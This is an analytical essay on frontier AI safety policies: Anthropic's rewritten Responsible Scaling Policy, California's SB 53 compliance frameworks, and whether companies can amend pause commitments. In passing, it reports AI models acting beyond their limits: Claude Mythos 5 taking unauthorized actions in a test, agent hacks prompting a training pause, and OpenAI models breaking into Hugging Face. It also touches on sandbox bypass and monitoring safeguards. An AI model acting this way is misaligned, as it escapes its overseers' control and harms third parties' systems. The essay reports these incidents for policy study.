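The appendix refers to what "we" have evidence for and what "we" believe. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic assigns questions of interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps propose changes. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. So these two people would normally decide whether the risk was contained, and probably also whether Anthropic was ahead.

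They must then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create.

If Anthropic uses that argument while it considers the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, an explanation of the benefits of continuing, and a list of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. An unacceptable risk from Anthropic's models was a reason to stop under the old promise, but it can now lead to a fuller report and two further approvals.

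Anthropic must have outside experts review one of its regular Risk Reports when the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust approves the reviewer and can request other reviews. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to delay a model.

### The changing definition of "highly capable"

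Both delay commitments depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defined in three different ways in less than five months. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, replaced this with two alternatives: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a year, for a ninefold total. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

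Version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to meet. The April version compared progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. The July version also compares it with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose the past record was ninefold a year, but progress without AI would now have slowed to fourfold. Under the April definition, 16-fold progress in a year would have counted as double, whereas the July definition requires 81-fold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, rather than AI that merely offsets a slowdown. The distinction is sensible, but it also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic would have to delay.

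*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before going public. In the draft of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

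Outside evidence suggests that it was already a close call in the summer whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at that time. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

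Readers cannot check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

The November determination may satisfy the first half of the trigger for a company in the lead. That half includes a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the filing gives no date for the future models it refers to. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and a determination about Anthropic's own progress doesn't provide that evidence. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

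### Commitments, recommendations and goals

The delay commitments are a small part of the RSP, whose statements vary widely in strength, and only some of them are promises. Anthropic calls the whole RSP a "voluntary framework" and deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance document.

Most of the firm commitments concern procedure. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show the full version to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Few commitments concern what its models may do or how well it must protect them. One is to maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop amateurs from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons.

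The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither hackers backed by a major government nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage consists mostly of work it will do, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity and using AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic doesn't promise that this work will meet the standard it recommends.

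The third group consists of targets in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one target was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Anthropic may revise these goals, and promises only to "strive" to avoid weakening one just because it can't meet it.

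Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic may consider a pause even when neither delay commitment applies. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which the delay commitments leave out, but Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

### Pauses outside the policy

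Anthropic has paused some of its work since giving up the promise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), teams moved to other work had to meet security criteria before they could return. This requirement is a more concrete condition for resuming than anything in the appendix.

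On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that Anthropic mainly wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

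These episodes weaken the claim that a company in this race can't pause on its own, at least when the pause lasts only weeks. They don't show that it would accept an open-ended delay. Amodei's essay presented the steps as voluntary, and Anthropic had chosen their length and conditions itself.

Amodei also announced a new rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) scathingly criticized the length of this period. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now compared Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

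The rule lasts only two weeks, but it is better defined than the commitments in the appendix. It starts when a training run ends, forbids one use of the model, and expires on a known date. Anthropic would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and it could keep training and selling models during that time. Amodei called the rule an experiment and hoped to formalize such steps over time.

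## The framework Anthropic published for California

On December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second safety document alongside its RSP. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the new document would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

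The RSP in force that day, version 2.2, still contained the promise to pause, but Anthropic had just declared that document voluntary. About two months later, Anthropic withdrew the promise. The announcement had praised SB 53 for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic didn't contradict itself, because it was referring to transparency practices, not to the pause, and it gave up the pause openly.

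### Whether the compliance framework includes the RSP

A legal document can adopt another's text without repeating it, which is called incorporation by reference. If the compliance framework contained a sentence such as "we will follow the Responsible Scaling Policy", breaking a commitment in that policy could violate SB 53.

Anthropic has tried to keep the two documents separate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that covers harms such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's numerical definition to "separate compliance frameworks". The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to meet every legal obligation.

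The compliance framework's revision history also suggests that it has its own text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety documents, reproduces the framework's changelog. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of the RSP, which had taken effect 16 days earlier. This revision would have been unnecessary if the framework had adopted the RSP's threshold by reference. A cross-reference on another subject could still bring in part of the RSP, but Anthropic mentions none when it explains how the documents relate.

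The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is itself a frontier AI framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that description fairly well. Anthropic's different definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help it much, since an existential threat would easily exceed the statute's threshold of 50 deaths. Anthropic also concedes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". Anthropic would probably still win, because the statute requires a developer to have "a" framework, and Anthropic has published one and identified it. If courts enforced every other safety policy too, companies would have a reason to publish nothing beyond the legal minimum, which would be an odd result for a transparency law.

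Breaking an RSP commitment would therefore probably not violate SB 53 unless the compliance framework covers the same conduct. For example, Anthropic promises in the RSP to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and the compliance framework also addresses mitigations for those weapons. If both documents describe the same protections, removing them would breach both. California could enforce the RSP's delay commitments only if the compliance framework contained similar ones.

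### What the compliance framework covers

The compliance framework covers more kinds of harm than the RSP. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's safety practices, lists the RSP's thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so the law probably explains much of the difference.

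The compliance framework also covers harmful manipulation, though SB 53 doesn't list it. Anthropic uses the framework for other laws too, and the changelog refers to "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI Act. California could probably enforce a sentence about manipulation only if the manipulation threatened one of the harms in the state's definition.

Section 2.4 of the framework sets capability tiers for each category of risk. Automated AI research is the second tier under "Sabotage and Loss of Control". This classification could help the Attorney General connect automated research to loss of control, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does cover. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the two are unrelated when its own framework lists automated research under loss of control.

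Anthropic may already have reached the second tier. Since July, the tier's threshold has followed the RSP's, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met the RSP threshold. Unless the two definitions still differ in some detail, Anthropic now has a duty to comply with whatever safeguards the framework attaches to that tier.

### Promises, practices and discretion

An operative sentence in a framework can be a testable promise, a description of practice or a statement of discretion. Outsiders with the right records can check whether a company kept a testable promise. A description binds the company only if some conduct would contradict it, and a statement of discretion leaves the choice to the company. The table applies this test to the provisions that Zhu quotes or describes:

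| Provision | Type | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7.1: Anthropic will publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | Testable promise | Missing the deadline or omitting the justification |
| Section 3: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness" | Description of practice | Running no tests, or having no independent review |
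| Section 3: penetration tests and similar exercises "aim to help defenses remain robust" | Description of practice | Abandoning the exercises, but not failing to stop an attack |
| Section 3: Anthropic uses what it learns to strengthen its security "over time" | Description that leaves wide discretion | Ignoring the findings altogether |
| Section 2.4: capability tiers for each risk | Definition | Nothing, until another sentence attaches a consequence to a tier |

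The only provision here with a deadline concerns paperwork. The security provisions describe real activities, but "regularly" could mean every week or every two years. Zhu still classifies present-tense statements of practice among the strongest commitments, because companies use the present tense in policy documents to describe standing obligations. A court could take the same view, in which case Anthropic would be in breach if it had no independent reviewer at all.

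The passages on mitigations and deployment decisions matter most for a pause. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. If the framework said "We review our safeguards before each release," it would describe a practice, and Anthropic could violate it only by skipping the review. "We will not release a model until its safeguards are in place" would be a testable promise and, in effect, a pause condition. "We may delay a release where appropriate" would leave the decision to Anthropic.

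Anthropic hasn't described any sentence in the framework as requiring a pause. Its announcement summarizes the relevant part as explaining "our approach to mitigations", the same summary appears on its Transparency Hub, and none of the four changelog entries mentions adding or removing a pause. Anthropic presents itself as careful and would have good reason to advertise a legally enforceable promise to pause, so its silence is some evidence that the framework doesn't contain one. This isn't conclusive, because a pause can be implicit, as it was in the 2023 RSP.

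The details of any such rule would matter as much as its existence, particularly whether it covered internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A rule that applied only to public releases would have allowed that use.

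SB 53 also requires the compliance framework to cover internal governance. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If the framework has the same arrangement, Anthropic would breach it by letting someone else approve a release, but a poor decision by those two officials would not in itself be a breach.

### A threshold crossed before the safeguards are ready

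Suppose Anthropic's tests show in March 2027 that a new model has reached the second tier for automated research. The security team needs three more months to finish protecting the weights, but the sales team wants to release the model and researchers want to use it to build the next one.

Anthropic would first have to carry out whatever review its framework describes. Skipping the review would be the clearest violation of SB 53 in this example, and it would be fairly easy to prove from the company's records.

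If the reviewers found the safeguards inadequate, the next step would depend on how the framework connects safeguards to tiers, because SB 53 itself would not specify one. If the framework contained the sentence "Models at this tier have the following protections", followed by a list, releasing the model without those protections would contradict it, so Anthropic would have to wait three months. If the wording were "We apply mitigations appropriate to the tier", Anthropic could decide that partial protections were appropriate and release the model immediately. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, so the vaguer wording would be more typical of the industry.

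The law is harder to apply to further training, because a framework can cover all ten required topics without restricting such training. Researchers' use of the new model to build its successor would count as internal use, which the review would have to cover if it was extensive.

Anthropic's earlier policy gave a much firmer answer. Version 2.0 of the RSP, from 2024, allowed the company to use interim measures while it finished its safeguards, but only if they gave the same level of assurance. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, also contained a specific rule about training. If a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security wasn't ready, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The table compares the policies, treating the earlier safeguards as equivalent to those in the example:

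| Document | Releasing the model | Training a more capable one |
|---|---|---|
| RSP version 2.2 | Allowed only with the required safeguards or equally strong interim measures | Pause until the required security is in place |
| RSP version 3.4 | Delay as needed if Anthropic leads or its competitors have strong safety measures; otherwise strongly consider a pause | The same |
| SB 53 and the compliance framework | Review the safeguards; wait only if the framework makes them a condition of release | Wait only if Anthropic chose to include a rule on training |

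SB 53's penalties apply only to breaches of the duties in the last row. In February 2026, before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had both the firm promise in the first row and the legal duty in the last row, but they were in separate documents.

### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A company that can be penalized for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. SB 53 adds to this incentive because, as Delaney and colleagues note, it requires developers to follow their plans but sets no minimum standard for those plans.

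The changes to Anthropic's security audit provisions fit this argument. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic expected security audits to include independent checks of its threat modeling, a sampling-based audit of whether its controls worked, and tests by red-teamers (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with a record in recognized competitions. Anthropic dropped this passage in version 3.0. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the compliance framework's sentences about regular testing and independent review. That framework is enforceable, but it omits nearly all of the earlier detail.

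The newer wording is less detailed than the older wording but firmer about independent reviews. In the older version, Anthropic committed to "develop plans" for audits and described what it expected them to include. The newer sentence states that independent reviews happen, so a company that had only a plan would be in breach.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is much weaker evidence for the argument. Anthropic removed the promise from a voluntary document and blamed competition, so SB 53's penalties don't directly explain the change. They might explain why Anthropic didn't name the RSP as its SB 53 framework in December, when doing so could have made the pause enforceable. But it also makes sense to keep the requirements of several laws in one document and the company's own priorities in another. The timing alone can't show which reason mattered more.

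Another developer, xAI, changed its framework after the law took effect. On December 30, 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, had replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The new framework's condition for deploying a model included "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether models lie. This standard was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but it was testable. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a statement that it "applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk". Outsiders can't test whether xAI does this without knowing the criteria.

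The revisions as a whole give the argument mixed support. Zhu found that xAI's December version weakened one commitment, strengthened three and added five. If fear of enforcement were the main influence, that version would likely have weakened more commitments, since it was published two days before enforcement began. The June version fits the argument better, with 24 commitments weakened or removed, 10 strengthened and 10 added.

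Meta shows that a company can keep a fairly firm rule under the new law. The instruction in its framework for models that reached the "high" risk threshold used to be "Do not release". In April 2026, Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", in a revision that also added 57 commitments. But Meta promises in the new text that it "will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that its mitigations can withstand attacks. This is a pause on deployment with a condition for ending it, though "strong" is open to interpretation.

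Zhu also compared revisions across companies. In versions published before 2026, 78 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, compared with 72 percent in later versions. Anthropic's RSP rewrite accounts for nearly half of the later weakenings, although it isn't the company's SB 53 framework. Without Anthropic's revisions, the shares calculated from Zhu's counts are 76 percent before 2026 and 60 percent afterward. Companies were already weakening their commitments before the law took effect, and the rate doesn't appear to have risen since. The comparison can't isolate the law's effect because the two periods cover different companies and include Naver, a South Korean developer. It also depends on judgments about wording, which Claude models made and Zhu reviewed without a second human coder.

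SB 53 seems to encourage companies to cover more subjects while giving them a reason to be less specific about each one. This would explain both the breadth of Anthropic's compliance framework and its loose wording on security audits. A vaguer promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection. GovAI observed that Anthropic lowered none of its existing mitigations when it rewrote the RSP. But if Anthropic later wanted to lower one, a vague framework would make it harder for California to object.

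### What limits vagueness

SB 53 limits how vague a company's framework can be. A company whose framework left out capability thresholds or the security of model weights would violate the statute even if it followed that framework fully. An extremely vague passage might also be a violation, because a company that says only that it has criteria has arguably not described its approach. The Attorney General could make that argument about xAI's sentence on acceptable risk, unless the rest of the document supplied the criteria. It is unclear how much detail is enough, and Delaney and colleagues conclude that developers have significant discretion over what they report about internal use.

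The ban on misleading statements also limits large developers, because they must keep reporting what they did. They must issue a report with each new frontier model, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In the March example, Anthropic could not legally state in these reports that it had finished protecting the weights.

The ban also covers statements firmer than the framework. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic writes that when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards around security and deployment", a simpler and stronger assurance than the RSP now gives. If Anthropic repeated this after deciding to release the March model without those safeguards, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading, even if nothing in the compliance framework prohibited the release.

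Anthropic has argued for this kind of rule in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework. The company reasoned that a clear violation would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply and focus enforcement on "purposeful misconduct". Employees are often the only people who can compare a company's reports with what happened, so protecting them makes the ban more useful.

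But a ban on false statements doesn't bind Anthropic to a promise it never made. If the framework left the release decision to Anthropic's judgment, the company could complete its review, release the March model with unfinished safeguards and describe them accurately in its report. California would then have no broken promise or false statement to penalize.

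## Changing a framework before it binds

A firm promise binds a company under SB 53 only while it remains in the company's framework. Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and no official has to approve the new version. A company that expects to have to pause could therefore remove the clause that would require it. It is unclear how soon the removal would take effect.

### SB 53's rules on revision

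According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The review can end without any change, and the developer doesn't have to publish its findings. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material", so the developer first decides whether a change needs a justification.

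The act does not prohibit a company from weakening its framework. The new version must still cover the ten required topics, but the company may raise a threshold, drop a safeguard or replace "we will" with "we may".

Companies can set themselves a stricter procedure, because one of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the company updates it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy SB 53 and European rules, lists the officials who may propose updates and puts the legal department in charge of the process. OpenAI promises to present material updates to a board committee "for oversight" and to publish the changes and its reasons "within 30 days of the update". Skipping the committee would breach the framework, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the committee will approve a change or see it before it takes effect.

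Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP, has stricter timing than its enforceable compliance framework. Anthropic publishes a new RSP by the date it takes effect, but the compliance framework allows 30 days after a material update for the changelog and justification.

### A release two days after the test

Suppose that Saltmarsh AI is now large enough to need a framework, and that its published version contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on our weapons-planning test until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards." Events then move quickly:

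- **Day 0:** A new model scores 63 percent.
- **Day 1:** The chief executive signs a revised framework, under which Saltmarsh will only "consider further safeguards" after such a score.
- **Day 2:** Saltmarsh releases the model without outside testing.
- **Day 30:** It publishes the revised framework and a justification, a day before the deadline.

Whether the release was lawful depends on which version was binding on day 2. Saltmarsh would argue that the new version was. The penalty section applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the act defines a framework as documented protocols, whether or not they are published. The 30-day rule also seems to be written on the assumption that a company changes its framework before publishing the change.

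The Attorney General would point out that a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a single framework, so the version it follows should be the one on its website. On this reading, the 30 days are a deadline for replacing an outdated document, and a private revision can't excuse conduct before it is published. Otherwise, outsiders who saw a company break a published promise couldn't tell whether the promise was still in force, and a dishonest company could write a revision after breaking the promise and backdate it.

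Saltmarsh has a slightly better argument from the wording, but the Attorney General's reading fits the law's purpose much better, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally in favor of that purpose. The Attorney General's reading would also put very little burden on honest companies, since even a company in a hurry can publish a revision the day it's adopted. No court has decided which reading is correct.

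A breach that occurred before the revision should survive it on either reading. SB 53 has no provision that makes a revision retroactive, and the penalty is for failing to comply, which a later change of rule doesn't undo. But on day 0 Saltmarsh hadn't yet broken anything, because its promise concerned releases. Other promises would have produced different results:

| Original promise | What Saltmarsh does | If the new version binds from day 1 | If the old version binds until day 30 |
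|---|---|---|---|
| No release without outside testing | Releases the model on day 2 | No breach | Breach on day 2 |
| Stop training as soon as a model scores above 60 percent | Keeps training from day 0 | Breach until the revision on day 1 | Breach until publication on day 30 |
| Inform the board within seven days of such a score | Never informs the board | No breach | Breach once day 7 passes |

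A promise to act immediately is therefore the hardest for a company to avoid by amending its framework, because it leaves less time to change the rule than a promise about a later step, such as a release.

The revision itself could also be a breach. If Saltmarsh's framework required the board to review material changes before they took effect, the chief executive would have violated that rule by signing the revision on day 1. The Attorney General could then argue that the old version was still in force on day 2, regardless of how the publication question is answered.

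### What the company must disclose

Saltmarsh would struggle to keep the change secret for the full 30 days. The report SB 53 requires with each new model would be due on day 2, while the old promise was still on the company's website.

If the report stated that Saltmarsh had followed its framework but didn't mention the revision, readers would assume it meant the published version. The Attorney General could call the statement misleading even if the release was lawful. Saltmarsh would have difficulty using the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because its chief executive had signed the revision the day before. The safest course would be to disclose the revision in the report.

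This safeguard doesn't apply if Saltmarsh uses the model only inside the company, because it then owes the public no report. Its periodic reports on internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. A secret revision could govern several weeks of internal use before anyone outside learned of it.

The justification that Saltmarsh publishes on day 30 doesn't have to be good. Publishing none would be a violation, since the penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant document". A sentence such as "We updated our framework to reflect evolving best practices" is a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that the law requires a justification for "that modification", and that a sentence which would fit any change doesn't justify this one. Saltmarsh could reply that legislators would have asked for detailed reasons if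 they had wanted them. No court has decided how much explanation is enough.

Companies may also redact the justification to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it later.

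A false justification carries more legal risk than a poor one. Suppose Saltmarsh writes that new research showed its threshold to be too cautious, but its emails show that it wanted to release before a competitor. It has probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is a separate violation. Writing "We changed the rule because it would have delayed our release" would be terrible publicity, but it would be a true justification.

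### Clauses that loosen without an amendment

A framework can also contain exceptions. A company that uses one to relax a rule hasn't modified the text, so it doesn't have to publish a justification.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's broader safety policy, has an exception for less careful competitors. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

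- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that contains this statement, also lists fairly demanding conditions for any adjustment. One is that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change, which resembles what SB 53 requires for an amendment, though OpenAI set no deadline for doing so.

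Another passage in the policy has no such conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing that it had.

Anthropic's RSP commitment to delay its work while it leads can similarly lapse because of a competitor's progress, without any change to the policy. OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor has done before it uses its exception, whereas Anthropic's commitment depends on what Anthropic believes about its own position.

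Both clauses are in policies that the companies keep separate from their SB 53 frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no exception for competitors, but some of its standards can change without one. OpenAI places a model in the lowest tier for cyberattacks if the help it gives is "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources improve every year. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier instead uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, which stays fixed however many powerful models other companies release.

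SB 53's exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere doesn't apply if the other source is a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss its model's weapons advice on the ground that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. It could still take the competitor into account when deciding which safeguards to apply.

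If Saltmarsh's original framework had allowed it to drop outside testing whenever a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards, Saltmarsh could have released its own model on day 2 without revising the framework. The Attorney General would then have to show that no competitor had released such a model, or that Saltmarsh had failed to meet another condition of the exception.

### Whether free amendment empties the duty

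ARI argues that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety. If an unpublished revision is binding, the company doesn't have to publish first. Anthropic had praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. Both claims can be true, because a company can abandon a commitment openly. ARI and Anthropic differ mainly over how much publicity deters a company from doing so.

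Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its RSP suggests that publicity has limited influence, even on a company that markets itself on safety. Critics objected, but Anthropic kept the change. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to explain the change, since the RSP was voluntary, but the law would produce the same kind of publicity.

There is still a good case for letting companies revise their rules. Scott Singer and colleagues warn in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that premature rules risk "entrenching ineffective policies", and OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how quickly a safety policy can become outdated. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update its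 policy before any model got that far. The update was still under way eleven days after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The changes OpenAI described at that point made its practices stricter. It had not previously monitored every training run and internal use where models had access to tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitored all use of Astra with tools and required stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. It would make little sense for a law to hold OpenAI to its 2025 practices after the company had found them inadequate.

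But the same episode shows why the timing of a revision matters. Companies may put off writing the details of a rule until a model is close to triggering it, which is also when a weaker rule would be most profitable. The case for flexibility supports better tests and new safeguards, but it is a much weaker defense of Saltmarsh, whose only new information between day 0 and day 1 was that its rule was about to cost it money.

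ARI also wants rules that can change. It proposes letting a federal agency set standards and adjust what frameworks must cover. It disagrees with Anthropic mainly about whether companies alone should decide how the rules change.

Even though a company can freely amend its framework, SB 53's duty to follow it is still useful for routine promises, such as testing every model, because the company has little reason to rewrite the framework each time one becomes inconvenient. A pause condition is more vulnerable because it may apply only once in several years, when keeping it could hurt the company far more than the bad publicity from removing it.

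### Notice periods and freezes

The smallest fix would be a rule that a weaker framework takes effect only when the company publishes it. Saltmarsh could still have released its model on day 2, but it would have had to publish the weaker framework first.

A required notice period would go further. If a weaker rule could take effect only 30 days after publication, and Saltmarsh published its revision on day 1, the old promise would remain in force until day 31. Employees, customers and the Attorney General would have a month to respond, although none of them could veto the change. But a company would also have to follow a mistaken rule for another month, and the delay would achieve nothing if the 63 percent score had come from a faulty test.

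Legislators could instead prohibit changes while a company is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This would prevent what Saltmarsh did on day 1, but it is hard to define when such a decision begins. A company that expected a bad result could revise its framework the day before the test. The decision can also take a long time. OpenAI first thought on August 7 that Astra might have reached the threshold, and 25 days later, on September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. A company that tests new models continuously might always be in the middle of a decision.

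A freeze would have to allow stricter rules, or it could block improvements like those OpenAI made in August. Somebody would then have to decide which changes were stricter. OpenAI's 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category and removed persuasion from the policy, but it also added work on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. The revision as a whole would be difficult to classify as stricter or weaker, so a freeze would probably have to apply clause by clause.

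Any limit on weakening a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less. That incentive would be strongest under a permanent ban, because a company could never withdraw a promise that turned out to be unwise, and weaker under a notice period, which would only delay the withdrawal.

A company could adopt a notice period without waiting for the legislature. Saltmarsh could write in its framework that no weaker rule takes effect until 30 days after publication. SB 53 would then require Saltmarsh to keep that commitment. If the commitment also covered its own removal, Saltmarsh would have to give 30 days' notice before deleting it.

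## OpenAI's releases measured against its own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

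OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### The disputed sentence

The Preparedness Framework has a table of capability thresholds, the harm each could lead to, and the safeguards OpenAI should apply. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. That column doesn't mention how autonomous the model has to be.

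In the column on harm, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says the company had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

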